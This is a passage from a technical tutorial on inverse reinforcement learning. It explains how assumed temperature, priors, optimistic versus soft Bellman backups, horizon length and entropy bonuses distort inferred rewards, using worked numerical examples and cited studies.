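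The ferry weight also falls in absolute terms once α̂ exceeds 1, while the weight for travel time is still rising. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) has the same effect, written for θ instead of u. It combines a Gaussian prior of variance σ₀² with the Boltzmann model on optimal values, and the prior enters the update with an effective variance of σ₀²/α. The paper describes a high temperature as driving the inferred rewards further apart. That is right if one holds fixed the effective variance, which is what its table of settings lists. If one holds σ₀² fixed instead, the effective variance goes to zero as the temperature rises, and the rewards return to the prior.

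*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024) reports that when the assumed temperature is low enough, the likelihood ratio between two candidate rewards becomes so extreme that the prior has no practical influence. Its remedy is to raise the likelihood ratio, but not the prior ratio, to a power below 1 during the search.

A simpler precaution is to define the prior in units of temperature by keeping σ/α̂ constant. When α̂ doubles, the coefficient on the squared weights should then fall to a quarter of its previous value, or to half for a penalty on absolute values. A prior with a non-zero mean pulls the weights toward a fixed value, so its mean has to scale with α̂ as well.

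#### Limits on the reward

If the analyst compares only a few candidate rewards, c·r may not be among them, and the analyst will then pick whichever of the other candidates fits best. Suppose the agent at the junction has the usual rewards of 1 and 0.5 and a temperature of 1, so that it goes direct 29% of the time. The analyst assumes α̂ = 0.1 and considers two hypotheses. In the first, the reward is 1 for going direct and 0.5 for each of the four options, and in the second these values are swapped.

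At the assumed temperature, the true hypothesis predicts that the agent goes direct 97% of the time, and the false one predicts 0.2%. Neither is close to the actual rate of 29%, but the false one fits better, with an average log-likelihood of −1.87 per choice against −2.59 for the true one. After a hundred choices, the analyst would be practically certain of a reward that reverses the agent's preference. If the scale had been free to vary, the same analyst at the same temperature would have inferred 0.1 and 0.05, which gives the right ranking.

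Requiring the reward to have length 1 causes the same problem if the temperature is also fixed. Zhu and colleagues require this length but estimate the temperature from the data, so the constraint removes only the redundancy between the reward's scale and the temperature. Rescaling the reward after the fit, as Vuorio and colleagues do to bring it into a known range, is also harmless.

An upper limit on the size of rewards matters only when α̂ is too high. The inferred rewards then need to be larger, and the largest reach the limit first, so the differences among the strongest preferences shrink or disappear. If α̂ is too low, the rewards need to be smaller, which a limit normally allows.

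### Refitting at twice the temperature

We can test whether the error is only one of scale even if we don't know the true temperature. We fit the model to the same data at α̂ and again at 2α̂, keeping every prior, anchor and limit unchanged, then divide each inferred reward by its assumed temperature. If the temperature affects only the scale, the two results agree up to shaping.

To compare them one has to remove the shaping. Zhu and colleagues give a recipe for a known environment:

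1. Average the reward over the actions in each state, with fixed weights such as equal ones.
2. Treat these averages as a reward and compute the value h(s) of an agent that picks its actions at random with those weights.
3. Subtract h(s) from each reward and add γ times the expected h at the next state.

The centred reward averages to zero in every state, and two rewards that differ only by shaping have the same centred version. If the environment is deterministic but too large to compute the centred reward, one can compare pairs of paths that have the same length, start and end. Shaping adds the same amount to the total discounted reward of both paths, so it doesn't affect the difference between them.

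It is worth looking at the rewards both before and after centring, and at the likelihood, because the pattern points to the cause.

| Reward ÷ temperature, before centring | After centring | Likelihood | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Same | Pure scale |
| Changes | Same | Same | Non-zero anchor, or the search stopped at a different equivalent reward |
| Changes | Changes | Same | Value rule that doesn't scale, such as an entropy weight left at 1 |
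| Changes | Changes | Changes | Prior, penalty, limit on rewards, or a search that hasn't converged |

The third row applies when the reward can take a separate value for each state and action. If the reward is instead linear in a few features, a value rule that doesn't scale will usually change the likelihood too.

Some failures occur only because the search stops before it converges. The gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the reward is inversely proportional to the assumed temperature, so a search with a fixed step size and a fixed number of steps makes less progress at 2α̂. Starting the second fit from twice the first reward avoids this. If the identity holds, that point is already the optimum and the fit should stay there. The comparison should leave out actions the agent never took. Without a prior, the likelihood keeps improving as their rewards fall, so their inferred values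 depend mainly on when the search stopped.

If a library fixes the temperature at 1, one can still test α̂ = 2 by dividing all anchors, prior widths and limits by 2 and refitting. The result is the reward at α̂ = 2 already divided by its temperature, so one can compare it directly with the original fit.

### A pass doesn't validate the recursion

The test detects constants that fail to scale. It can't choose between recursions that all scale correctly, because with a flexible reward each of them can reproduce any policy that gives every action a positive probability. Apart from shaping, the rewards they infer are:

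| Recursion | Inferred reward |
|---|---|
| Soft backup | α̂ log π(a\|s) |
| Optimal values | α̂ × (log π(a\|s) − log of the largest probability in s) |
| Averaged backup | α̂ × (log π(a\|s) + entropy of π in s) |

The reward from each recursion is α̂ times a quantity computed from the policy alone, so dividing by α̂ gives the same result for any α̂, and every recursion passes the test. But the rewards from different recursions differ by amounts that vary from state to state, and in general neither scaling nor shaping can remove these differences.

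Consider a soft agent at the original junction with α = 0.5. It goes direct 40% of the time, because the bonus for four options slightly outweighs the lower reward. An analyst who uses the soft backup infers that direct pays more than a path through the junction, by 0.5 at α̂ = 0.5 and by 1 at α̂ = 1. Another analyst, who uses optimal values, infers that direct pays less, by 0.19 and 0.39. Both analysts fit the choices perfectly and both pass the test, but the second has the ranking of the two routes wrong at every temperature. (With the entropy weight stuck at 1, the inferred advantage of direct divided by α̂ would be 2.39 at the lower temperature and 1.00 at the higher, and the test would fail as it should.)

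This illustrates the "only if" half of the theorem in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The Boltzmann model is robust to a wrong temperature but not to an agent that follows a different recursion. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* similarly notes that the soft backup yields a well-defined reward for any such policy, whether or not that is the agent's actual reward.

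Distinguishing the recursions requires evidence that was not used in the fit. For example, closing two of the four exits at the junction would raise the share of trips on which the soft agent goes direct from 40% to 58%, while the model with optimal values predicts no change.

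## Handling chance: optimism and risk-seeking under random transitions

In the worked examples so far, each action led to a single certain next state, so the trajectory model and the soft backup agreed. They differ when an action can have several outcomes. The soft backup averages the values of the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities, while the trajectory model gives extra weight to the better states, by an amount that depends on the temperature.

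### From whole paths to the optimistic backup

The trajectory model gives each path a probability proportional to the product of its transition probabilities, multiplied by exp(return/α). Levine (2018) treats this formula as a conditional probability and derives a decision rule from it in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*.

Suppose each step succeeds with probability exp(r/α), where r is the reward for that step, and otherwise fails. Rewards must then be zero or negative, which we can ensure by subtracting the largest reward from all of them. Now suppose an agent chooses its actions uniformly at random, and we keep only the paths on which every step succeeded. If every state has the same number of actions, the remaining paths are distributed exactly as in the trajectory model.

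Let B(s,a) be the probability that every step from here on succeeds, given action a in state s, and let B(s) be the same quantity before the agent has chosen. Then

B(s,a) = exp(r(s,a)/α) × (expected B at the next state)

B(s) = Σ B(s,a), up to a constant factor.

Setting Q = α log B(s,a) and V = α log B(s) turns this into

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + α log E[exp(V/α)]

V(s) = α log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/α)

where E averages over the next states. The equation for V is the same as in the soft backup. The equation for Q is the optimistic backup, which has α log E[exp(V/α)] in place of the expected V. With only one possible next state, the logarithm and the exponential cancel and the difference disappears.

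The optimism comes from keeping only the successes. Unlucky paths mostly fail, so lucky outcomes are more common among the survivors than in nature. Levine describes the result as an agent that can control the transitions as well as its own actions, but pays a penalty for moving them away from their true probabilities. Written out, this is

α log E[exp(V/α)] = the maximum over q of (average V under q) − α × Σ q log(q/p)

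where p gives the true probabilities of the outcomes and q the ones the agent would like. The calculation that produced the softmax rule in the background section also proves this identity. The sum is zero if q equals p and grows as they move apart, so α is in effect the price of luck. Turning a fair coin toss into a certain win costs α log 2, or 0.69α.

### A gamble of +1 or −100

Suppose an agent can take a sure 0 or a gamble that pays +1 or −100 with equal probability. Under the soft backup, the gamble's value is its mean, −49.5, at every temperature.

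| Temperature α | Optimistic value of the gamble | P(gamble), optimistic backup | P(gamble), soft backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.93 | 0.9999 | under 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.58 | under 0.001 |
| 1.44 | 0 | 0.50 | under 0.001 |
| 10 | −5.9 | 0.36 | 0.007 |
| 100 | −37.3 | 0.41 | 0.38 |

At low temperatures the optimistic value is almost exactly 1 − 0.69α, the good outcome's reward minus the penalty for making it certain. The size of the loss hardly affects this value, so replacing −100 with −1,000,000 would not change the first three rows.

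Optimism therefore grows as the temperature falls. A low temperature normally represents a competent agent, but with the optimistic backup, an agent near zero temperature values each action by its best possible outcome, however unlikely. If an outcome has a one-in-a-million chance, that lowers its value by only 13.8α, or 0.14 at α = 0.01. An analyst who lowers α̂ because the people in the data seem skilled is also assuming that they are more willing to gamble on unlikely good outcomes.

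For small risks there is a handy approximation. If the values of the outcomes vary by much less than α, then

α log E[exp(V/α)] ≈ mean of V + (variance of V)/(2α).

The formula is exact if V has a normal distribution. For the gamble at α = 100 it gives −36.7, close to the true −37.3. At α = 1 it gives about +1,226, more than a thousand times the best payoff, so large risks need the full expression.

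Discounting can introduce the same bias even in a deterministic environment. Levine treats a discount factor γ as a probability of 1 − γ that the process ends at each step, with no reward afterwards. The soft backup then simply multiplies the future value by γ, but under the optimistic backup the agent is also optimistic about when the process ends. With γ = 0.9 and α = 1, the optimistic backup values a future worth 10 at 9.89 instead of 9, and a future worth −10 at −2.30 instead of −9.

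### RiskyPath

Gleave and Toyer show the problem in RiskyPath, a small environment they simplified from an example in Ziebart's 2010 thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*. The agent can reach a goal worth +1 by a safe two-step route, or it can try a shortcut that leads to the goal in one step half the time and otherwise to a state worth −100.

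The safe route has the higher expected return at every discount factor γ. But the shortcut can reach the goal sooner, so an agent that believes it can influence chance outcomes in its favour may prefer it. If the agent receives each reward on arrival, the safe route has a value of γ and the shortcut has an optimistic value of about 1 − 0.69α. Under the trajectory model, the agent therefore favours the shortcut when γ is below 1 − 0.69α. At α = 1, γ would have to be below 0.31, which few analysts would use. At α = 0.1, γ only has to be below 0.93.

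Gleave and Toyer also point out that the trajectory model can make physically impossible predictions. If a transition has probability ε, no policy can produce paths containing it more often than ε, but the model can give those paths a higher probability. At α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, it gives the lucky shortcut a probability of 58%, although an agent that always tried the shortcut would succeed only half the time.

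### Trajectory entropy and causal entropy

The usual explanation for this behaviour is entropy. Gleave and Toyer show that trajectory entropy, the entropy of whole paths, is the causal entropy plus the entropy of the environment's transitions. Maximising the total therefore rewards the agent for choosing actions with uncertain outcomes. Gleave and Toyer, like Rawat and Rust, give this as the reason not to use trajectory entropy when transitions are random.

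That bias is real but too weak to explain RiskyPath. If an agent can't change the odds and receives its expected reward plus α times the entropy of the whole path, any fair coin toss earns it a bonus of α log 2, even with nothing at stake. At α = 1, the gamble of +1 or −100 would be worth −49.5 + 0.69, or −48.8, and the agent would still refuse it. The trajectory model produces reckless choices because it lets the agent change the odds, which gives no bonus for a toss with nothing at stake but a huge one when the stakes are high.

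Standard conditional models treat the whole sequence of states as known in advance, although the agent learns each next state only after it acts. In 2010, Ziebart and colleagues corrected this with causal entropy, which conditions each action only on what the agent has observed and done so far. They proved that, among all distributions that match the observed features, the one with the highest causal entropy has the smallest worst-case loss when predicting actions as the states come in. The 2008 treatment of random transitions has no such guarantee. The 2010 theorem concerns the prediction of actions, so it doesn't show that the inferred reward is correct.

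The older formula is still used. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, adds a factor for the dynamics to the path probabilities when the environment is stochastic. *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits the 2008 method with handling environmental randomness because it models a full distribution over trajectories, but such a distribution can still assign the wrong probabilities to chance events. *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* defines its expert as maximising reward plus the entropy of its actions, which leads to the soft backup, but then writes the path likelihood in the form of the trajectory model. These two steps are consistent only if transitions are deterministic.

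### What optimism does to an inferred reward

The scaling identity also holds for the optimistic backup, because multiplying V and α by c multiplies α log E[exp(V/α)] by c. In the trajectory model with all rewards free, a wrong temperature therefore only rescales the reward that would have been inferred at the right temperature. However, that reward may already be wrong, and no choice of α̂ will correct it.

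The problem doesn't show up in every fit. If every state and action has its own free reward, the solution α̂ log π(a|s) fits perfectly under either backup. It makes every soft value zero, and chance makes no difference when all outcomes have the same value. The two models give different results once something constrains the values of the outcomes, such as known payments or a reward built from a few features.

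#### A penalty that isn't there

Suppose a risk-neutral person is indifferent between a sure 0 and a gamble that pays +4 or −4 with equal probability. The analyst knows these payments and wants to find out whether the person gets any extra reward, positive or negative, from gambling itself.

With the soft backup, the gamble is worth 0, the same as the alternative, and the analyst correctly infers no extra reward for gambling at any α̂. With the optimistic backup, the gamble's payoffs are worth α̂ log cosh(4/α̂), which is always positive, so the analyst must infer a penalty of the same size for gambling to account for the person's indifference.

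| Assumed temperature α̂ | Inferred penalty for gambling |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.93 |
| 1 | 3.31 |
| 4 | 1.74 |
| 40 | 0.20 |

At α̂ = 1, the analyst would report that the person dislikes gambling about as much as losing 3.31. This penalty is an artifact of the model. It falls as α̂ rises, whereas an ordinary error of scale would make it grow in proportion to α̂. The payments fix the reward's scale, so the rest of the reward can't scale to compensate.

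The mistake shows up when the stakes change. If the analyst keeps the penalty of 3.31 and α̂ = 1, the model predicts that the person will accept a ±1 gamble only 5% of the time and a ±8 gamble 98% of the time. A risk-neutral person would accept each half the time.

The same example shows that ordinary potential shaping can change an optimistic agent's behaviour. If a coin toss has nothing at stake, adding a potential φ of 4 to one outcome state and −4 to the other leaves the reward for tossing the coin unchanged, because the expected φ is zero, but it turns the toss into the ±4 gamble. An optimistic agent treats the two tosses differently, although a soft agent doesn't. Shaping leaves an optimistic agent's behaviour unchanged only if it subtracts the φ of the state the agent actually reaches. The centring recipe from the previous section subtracts the expected φ, so it isn't valid for comparing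 two trajectory-model fits when transitions are random.

#### When the amount of chance varies

A distortion can occur even without known payments. Suppose a pilot tries to hold a position in gusty air. The pilot aims for a point at distance m from the target, and the wind adds normally distributed noise with variance Σ. The reward for ending up at distance x is −vx²/2, where v measures how much the pilot cares about precision.

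Under ordinary averaging, aiming at m is worth −vm²/2 minus a constant. The constant is the same for every aim, so the wind has no effect on the choice. Under the optimistic backup, the m² term shrinks by a factor of 1 + vΣ/α, because the agent expects the wind to push it in a helpful direction. To match a real pilot who doesn't expect this, the trajectory model has to exaggerate v. The value it infers is

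v̂ = c·v/(1 − vΣ/α)

where c is the scale factor α̂/α. With v = 1 and α = 2, this gives 1.05c in light wind (Σ = 0.1) and 2c in strong wind (Σ = 1). An analyst who fitted the two conditions separately would conclude that pilots care nearly twice as much about precision when it is windy. Changing α̂ multiplies both numbers equally, so the false difference remains. If vΣ is as large as α, no v̂ can reproduce the pilot's behaviour at all.

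The trajectory model is therefore most misleading when it is used to compare places or people that face different amounts of chance. When every action carries similar risk, much of the optimism cancels between actions.

### One number for noise and risk

In the trajectory model, α sets both how noisy the agent's choices are and how much it likes risk. These are separate traits, so fitting α to data on each will usually give different values.

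Suppose a person with a true temperature of 0.5 picks a sure 1 over a sure 0.5 in 73% of choices and is indifferent to the ±4 gamble. All payoffs are known, and there is no extra reward for gambling. At α̂ = 0.5, the trajectory model predicts the sure choice correctly but predicts that the person will gamble 99.9% of the time. To bring that down to 55%, the analyst has to raise α̂ to about 6.1, but the model then predicts 52% for the sure choice. Fitting both kinds of choice together gives an intermediate α̂ that predicts neither accurately.

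Control theorists use the same log-of-average-exponential with a parameter of its own. Watson, Abdulsamad and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Stochastic Optimal Control through Approximate Bayesian Input Inference*, describe risk-sensitive control, which goes back to Jacobson. Written for rewards instead of costs, it values a risky future at

(1/σ) log E[exp(σV)].

A positive σ makes the agent risk-seeking and a negative σ makes it risk-averse. As σ approaches zero, the expression becomes the ordinary average. If we use this expression in the equation for Q and keep α in the equation for V, noise and risk attitude can vary independently. The soft backup is the case σ = 0, and the trajectory model is the case σ = 1/α.

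The trajectory model thus allows only positive values of σ, which rules out risk aversion. Someone who is indifferent between a sure −1 and the ±4 gamble has a σ of about −0.13. The trajectory model would infer an even larger false penalty for gambling from this person's choices than from the risk-neutral person's.

An analyst can estimate α from choices among sure payoffs and σ from choices among gambles. σ has units of one over reward, so it must halve when α̂ doubles. Holding σ fixed breaks the scaling identity, just as an unscaled prior does.

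McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, separate noise from risk in another way. They infer which states an expert is trying to avoid. Earlier work used trajectory entropy and was limited to deterministic systems, so they switched to causal entropy. In their model, the expert accepts an action only if its probability of leading to a dangerous state on the next step is within the tolerance for that state. They estimate each tolerance from the riskiest action the expert took in the data, with a lower limit so that every state has at least one permitted action.

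McPherson and colleagues tested their method for inferring constraints on 100 simulated demonstrations in a grid where each move had a 10% chance of going in a random other direction. The method recovered the true constraints by the fifth round, but in the sixth it picked a false one at the edge of the area the demonstrations covered. They fixed the tolerance at 0.25 for both the true and the candidate constraints, so the experiment is weak evidence that the method can measure tolerance. They suggest that modeling human experts may require a more realistic treatment of risk.

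### The repair: holding the dynamics fixed

Levine's fix keeps the trajectory model as a target but holds the starting-state and transition probabilities at their true values, so the agent can change only its policy. Among the distributions over paths that this allows, the method finds the one closest to the trajectory model's. This is a form of variational inference, which approximates a complicated distribution by the nearest member of a simpler family.

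The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(q/p) under q, where q is now the candidate distribution over paths and p is the trajectory model's. Both contain the same physical probabilities, which cancel in the ratio. What remains, apart from a constant, is the average of

Σ log π(a|s) − return/α.

Minimising this is the same as maximising the expected return plus α times the causal entropy. Solving it backwards from the last step gives the soft Bellman backup, which uses the ordinary expected V. The gamble of +1 or −100 is then worth −49.5 again.

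Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018) take the same approach in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*. Their method learns from examples of desired outcomes instead of full demonstrations. They first derive an optimistic backup, note that it produces risk-seeking behaviour when transitions are random, and then use a variational derivation for that case.

In code that computes values over a table of states, the fix is often one line. Multiplying the transition probabilities by V gives the ordinary average, while multiplying them by exp(V/α) and then taking a logarithm gives the optimistic backup. To check which backup a program uses, one can give it a state whose only action leads with equal probability to final states worth 4 and −4. At α = 1, the soft backup returns 0 and the optimistic backup returns 3.31. The four-action test for the value recursion can't distinguish the two because every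 action in it ends the process.

#### Methods that assume deterministic transitions

Larger problems may have no such line to change. Gleave and Toyer describe two popular methods that rely on deterministic transitions to avoid needing a model of the environment.

Guided cost learning builds on the trajectory model. To estimate average features under the current reward, it samples paths from another policy and reweights them instead of solving for the policy. A path's weight is exp(return/α) divided by the probability that the sampling policy would choose its actions. The transition probabilities cancel, so the method can be used without them. But a path with a high return then gets a large weight even if the return was due to luck that no policy could repeat.

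Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's steps from those of a learned policy. It scores a step as g + γh(s′) − h(s), where s′ is the next state, g is the inferred reward and h is a learned shaping term. According to Rawat and Rust, the method's main guarantee holds if transitions are deterministic and the reward depends only on the state. At the optimum, g then equals the true reward plus a constant, and h equals the soft value plus a constant.

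With random transitions this separation is only approximate. If h is the soft value, an action's score rises when it leads somewhere good and falls when it doesn't. The expert's probability of choosing the action can't depend on an outcome that comes later, so no single score fits both the good and bad outcomes. Gleave and Toyer say that one can derive the method from the causal model, but that many of its key results still need deterministic transitions. When transitions are substantially random, an analyst should first test either method on simulated agents with a known reward and the same transitions.

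### When the optimistic backup is the right model

Some agents do seek risk. Choosing the action with the highest optimistic value maximises the average of exp(return/α), which suits someone who cares far more about a large win than about an equally large loss. But the trajectory model is right for such a person only if their risk attitude matches their choice noise, with σ = 1/α. Otherwise, the model with a separate σ is safer.

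The optimistic backup is also correct when the value is the logarithm of a probability of success. In one version of the problem that Fu and colleagues study, an agent wants some event to happen at least once, and exp(V) is the probability that it will. Averaging exp(V) over next states is then the ordinary rule for combining probabilities. Suppose one option gives a 25% chance of success, and another leads with equal probability to a state with a 50% chance or a state with a 1% chance. The second option is slightly better, since it succeeds 25.5% of the time. Averaging the logarithms, as the soft backup does, would make it look much worse, with a value of −2.65 against −1.39 for the first option.

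Some agents overestimate their control over chance, and Chan and colleagues included such optimists in their simulations. An optimistic model may recover an optimist's reward more accurately than a soft-optimal one, provided the model's degree of optimism matches the person's.

Finally, the agent may control something that the analyst has recorded as chance. For instance, a dataset might treat each green light as random, although an experienced driver times the approach to catch it. Outcomes can distinguish real control from mere belief in it. For the ±4 gamble at α = 1, the trajectory model predicts that people who take the gamble will win 99.97% of the time. If they win about half the time, they have no control over the outcome, whatever they believe, and any model used to predict what will happen to them should keep the true odds.

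## Checking horizon and number of actions

In the direct-or-junction example, the agent collects the entropy bonus once, at the junction. In a longer task, it collects a bonus at every step where it has a choice. The total depends on how many steps the task has and how many actions the model includes at each step. Analysts often choose both numbers without much thought.

### How the bonus accumulates

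Suppose every state offers m equivalent actions, with the same reward r and the same next state. If the next state has value V′, one soft backup gives α log(m exp((r + V′)/α)), which is r + V′ + α ln m. After T steps without discounting, the soft value is

V = Tr + αT ln m.

With an infinite horizon and a discount factor γ below 1, the entropy bonuses add up to α ln m/(1 − γ). Gleave and Toyer discount the entropy of later actions to keep it consistent with discounted returns, and because the sum would not converge otherwise.

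With four actions and α = 1, the discounted total is still 13.9 at γ = 0.9 and 138.6 at γ = 0.99, both much larger than a reward of 1 for reaching a goal.

The bonus acts like an extra reward of α ln m per step. The total from rewards earned at every step grows with T just as fast, so a longer horizon doesn't change its size relative to the total bonus. A one-off reward, such as a delivery fee, doesn't grow with T, so the total bonus will exceed it over a long enough horizon.

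The number of steps also depends on how the analyst records the behaviour. Sampling a driver's steering twenty times a second instead of ten doubles T. The reward per step halves, so the total reward stays the same, but the total bonus doubles unless the analyst also halves α. A temperature estimated at one sampling rate is therefore wrong at another.

### Two routes and an invented cost

Suppose a person chooses between two routes, each T steps long, with no discounting. Route A has one action per step and pays a known total of 5. Route B has two equivalent actions per step and an unknown reward b per step, whose true value is 0. The log-odds for A are

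(5 − Tb)/α − T ln 2.

There are 2^T ways to follow route B, and the temperature divides the rewards but not the logarithm of this number, T ln 2. At T = 10 there are 1,024 ways. If α = 0.5, the odds for A are exp(10) to 1,024, so the person takes A 96% of the time.

An analyst who observes the 96%, knows about the payment of 5 and assumes α̂ = 1 can match the data only if 5 − 10b = 10, which gives b = −0.5. The fit is perfect, but the inferred reward for each step on route B is −0.5, when the true reward is 0.

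For any assumed temperature, the fitted reward b̂ has to satisfy (5 − Tb̂)/α̂ = 5/α. With c = α̂/α, this gives

b̂ = (1 − c) × 5/T.

The true value is 0, so b̂ is also the error. If the assumed temperature is too high, the analyst infers a negative reward, and if it is too low, a positive one. For example, b̂ is +0.25 at α̂ = 0.25. b̂ cannot exceed 5/T, but it has no lower bound.

The number of actions doesn't appear in this formula, because T ln 2 is the same at every temperature and cancels. The error comes from the known payment, as it did with the non-zero anchors earlier. If the payment were also unknown, the analyst could infer a total of 10 for A and 0 for B, and these rewards would predict the right choices at every horizon.

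The duplicate actions matter once the horizon changes. Suppose A still gives a total reward of 5, but both routes now have a different number of steps.

| Steps T | True P(A) | Predicted, fit at α̂ = 0.25 | Predicted, fit at α̂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.999 | over 0.999 | 0.98 |
| 10 (fitted) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 15 | 0.40 | 0.005 | 0.89 |
| 20 | 0.02 | 0.000001 | 0.76 |

At T = 10, the rewards fitted at α̂ = 1 are 5 for A and −5 for B. Both are 5 below the correct values of 10 and 0, so the choice isn't affected. But B's shortfall is spread over its steps, so at T = 20 it doubles to 10, while A's is still 5. The log-odds for A are then too high by 5.

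If route B had only one action per step, the log-odds would be off by the same amount (15 instead of 10), but the error would go unnoticed because the person would almost certainly take A in either case. With two actions per step, the person actually switches from A to B at about 14 steps. The fit at α̂ = 1 puts the switch at about 26 steps, and the fit at α̂ = 0.25 at about 12.

### When the soft value is infinite

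Without discounting or a fixed horizon, the bonus may never stop growing. Suppose an agent can quit for a reward of 0 or continue by any of three actions, each of which costs 1 and leads back to the same choice. An ordinary optimiser quits at once. For the soft agent,

V = α log(1 + 3 exp((V − 1)/α)).

With z = exp(V/α) and p = 3 exp(−1/α), this becomes z = 1 + pz, so z = 1/(1 − p). Since z is an exponential, it must be positive, so p must be below 1. The soft value is therefore finite only if α is below 1/ln 3, or about 0.91. In that range, p is the probability of continuing, and the agent takes p/(1 − p) extra steps on average.

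| Temperature α | P(continue) | Expected extra steps | Soft value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.7 | 0.26 |
| 0.7 | 0.72 | 2.6 | 0.89 |
| 0.8 | 0.86 | 6.1 | 1.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.988 | 80 | 3.95 |
| 0.91 | 0.9997 | about 3,500 | 7.42 |
| 1 | – | – | infinite |

Having three ways to continue gives the agent an entropy bonus of α ln 3 per step. At α = 0.9 the bonus is 0.99, just under the step penalty of 1. When α is above 1/ln 3 ≈ 0.91, the bonus exceeds the penalty, so the agent always gains by putting off quitting.

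A small error in the temperature can therefore cause a huge error in the predicted length of the task if the cost is known. If the cost is estimated instead, the fit multiplies it by c, which leaves p unchanged and keeps the value finite.

Ziebart and colleagues noted in 2008 that when trips end in a state with zero reward, the sum over all paths can diverge even if every other reward is negative. They also noted that if the recorded trips all end, the weights that fit them best always give a finite sum. The search for those weights may still pass through others for which the sum is infinite.

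#### The condition on a road network

Transport researchers predict routes with the undiscounted soft backup, which they call the recursive logit model. *A tutorial on recursive models for analyzing and predicting path choice behavior* (2019) points out that a road network with cycles contains infinitely many paths. The model gives every outgoing road a positive probability.

Oyama (2022), in *Capturing positive network attributes during the estimation of recursive logit models*, puts exp(reward/α) for each road into a matrix, with a row for the current place and a column for the next. The equations for the values have a proper solution if the matrix's largest eigenvalue is below 1 in absolute value. Mai and Frejinger (2022), in *Undiscounted Recursive Path Choice Models*, proved that the backup is a contraction under certain parameter values, so repeating it converges to a single answer.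 According to Oyama, their condition is that exp(reward/α), summed over the available actions, is below 1 in every state.

This condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary. In the quitting example, the quit action alone contributes exp(0) = 1, so the condition never holds, even though the value is finite when α is below 0.91.

Barnes and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, leave out moves into the destination, which makes the sum in the example equal to p. They attribute the threshold to two opposing effects of path length. Longer paths are more numerous, but each is less likely because its total reward is lower. The loss is finite if the probability per path falls faster than the number of paths grows.

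Finding the largest eigenvalue can take a lot of computation, but it is never greater than the largest row sum, so the value is finite if every row sum is below 1. A row sum above 1 doesn't prove that the value is infinite. For example, if two places lead only to each other and to the destination, with row sums of 2 and 0.3, the largest eigenvalue is √0.6, or about 0.77.

The eigenvalue test applies only to deterministic transitions. When outcomes are random, the soft backup averages the values before taking exponentials, so the equations are no longer linear in exp(V/α). Still, if every action has at least some fixed chance of ending the process, that chance works like discounting and keeps the value finite.

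#### Failures during the search

Barnes and colleagues saw large spikes in the loss when rewards came close to zero, and traced them to this eigenvalue threshold. They limited the spikes with careful starting values, learning rates and stopping rules. Oyama notes that transport researchers often include only unattractive features, such as travel time, and add a large fixed penalty for U-turns. Neither guarantees a finite value at every step of the search. Restricting the features also prevents researchers from measuring anything people like, such as street greenery on a walking route.

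Some programs don't report the failure. In the quitting example at α = 1, solving the linear equation gives z = −9.65, which has no real logarithm. Repeating the backup instead gives values that keep rising by about 0.1 per round, so a program that stops after a fixed number of rounds returns a value that depends on that number.

#### Repairs that change the model

Discounting always gives a finite value, but it doesn't make the behaviour reasonable. At α = 1 and γ = 0.99, the agent in the example continues for about 19,000 steps on average before quitting, compared with about 8 at γ = 0.9. The predicted length depends mostly on a discount factor that the analyst may have added only to make the computation converge.

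Oyama caps the number of steps and keeps only places from which the traveller can still reach the destination within the remaining steps. With this cap, Oyama could estimate a positive effect of greenery on pedestrians' routes, which the ordinary model couldn't do. The capped model also fitted and predicted better, partly because it excludes long detours and routes with many loops. But the cap can influence the estimates, so Oyama recommends basing it on observed trips. Above the threshold, the cap strongly affects the number of steps taken. At α = 1, an agent limited to 10 extra steps takes 6 on average, while one limited to 100 takes 90.

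Barnes and colleagues use soft values for a limited number of steps and assume the traveller follows the single best route after that, so the entropy bonus stops accumulating. A limit of one step gives the Boltzmann model on optimal values, and no limit gives the full soft model. On real trips, a limit of 10 steps gave the most accurate routes and trained 70% faster than the full model. The average drive in their data had about 100 road segments. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may consider all nearby paths but use approximations further ahead. The result is only weak evidence about how people plan, because the best limited model matched 50.3% of drives exactly and the best full model 50.1%.

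Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Perturbed utility Markovian traffic equilibrium*, change the choice rule instead. Their model can give an unattractive road a probability of exactly zero, so it can exclude absurd detours without anyone ruling them out in advance. They also warn that repeating an undiscounted backup may fail to converge even when it has a unique solution, and give an algorithm that they prove converges for their model.

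### Entropy bonuses in trained agents

Machine learning engineers also use entropy bonuses when training agents on a reward they have specified. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) studies how this can go wrong. Because the reward in this setting is fixed in advance rather than inferred, it can't change to compensate for the temperature.

In their toy problem, an action is a number between −1 and 1. A negative first action leads to a good state, and any other leads to a bad one. In the good state, a second action between −0.1 and 0.1 gives a reward of 1, and any other gives −20. In the bad state, every action gives −1. The discount factor is 0.99.

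For continuous actions, the soft value uses an integral instead of a sum, so the length of a range of actions replaces the number of options. The good state has a soft value of about 1 + α ln 0.2, because only actions within a range of length 0.2 are useful there. The bad state has a soft value of −1 + α ln 2. At α = 1, the discounted values are −0.603 for the good state and −0.304 for the bad one, so the soft agent prefers the bad state.

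The two values are equal when 2 = α ln 10, which gives α ≈ 0.87. Below that temperature the soft agent prefers the good state.

At α = 1, an exact soft agent mildly prefers the bad state, going there 57% of the time. But when Zhang and colleagues trained an agent with soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm that maximises reward plus entropy, almost all of its attempts ended in the bad state. Their version represents the policy as a bell curve, which can't easily split its probability between two separate regions. The curve settled in the middle of the wrong half. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which they ran without an entropy bonus, learned to make the right choice.

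#### The bifurcation theorem

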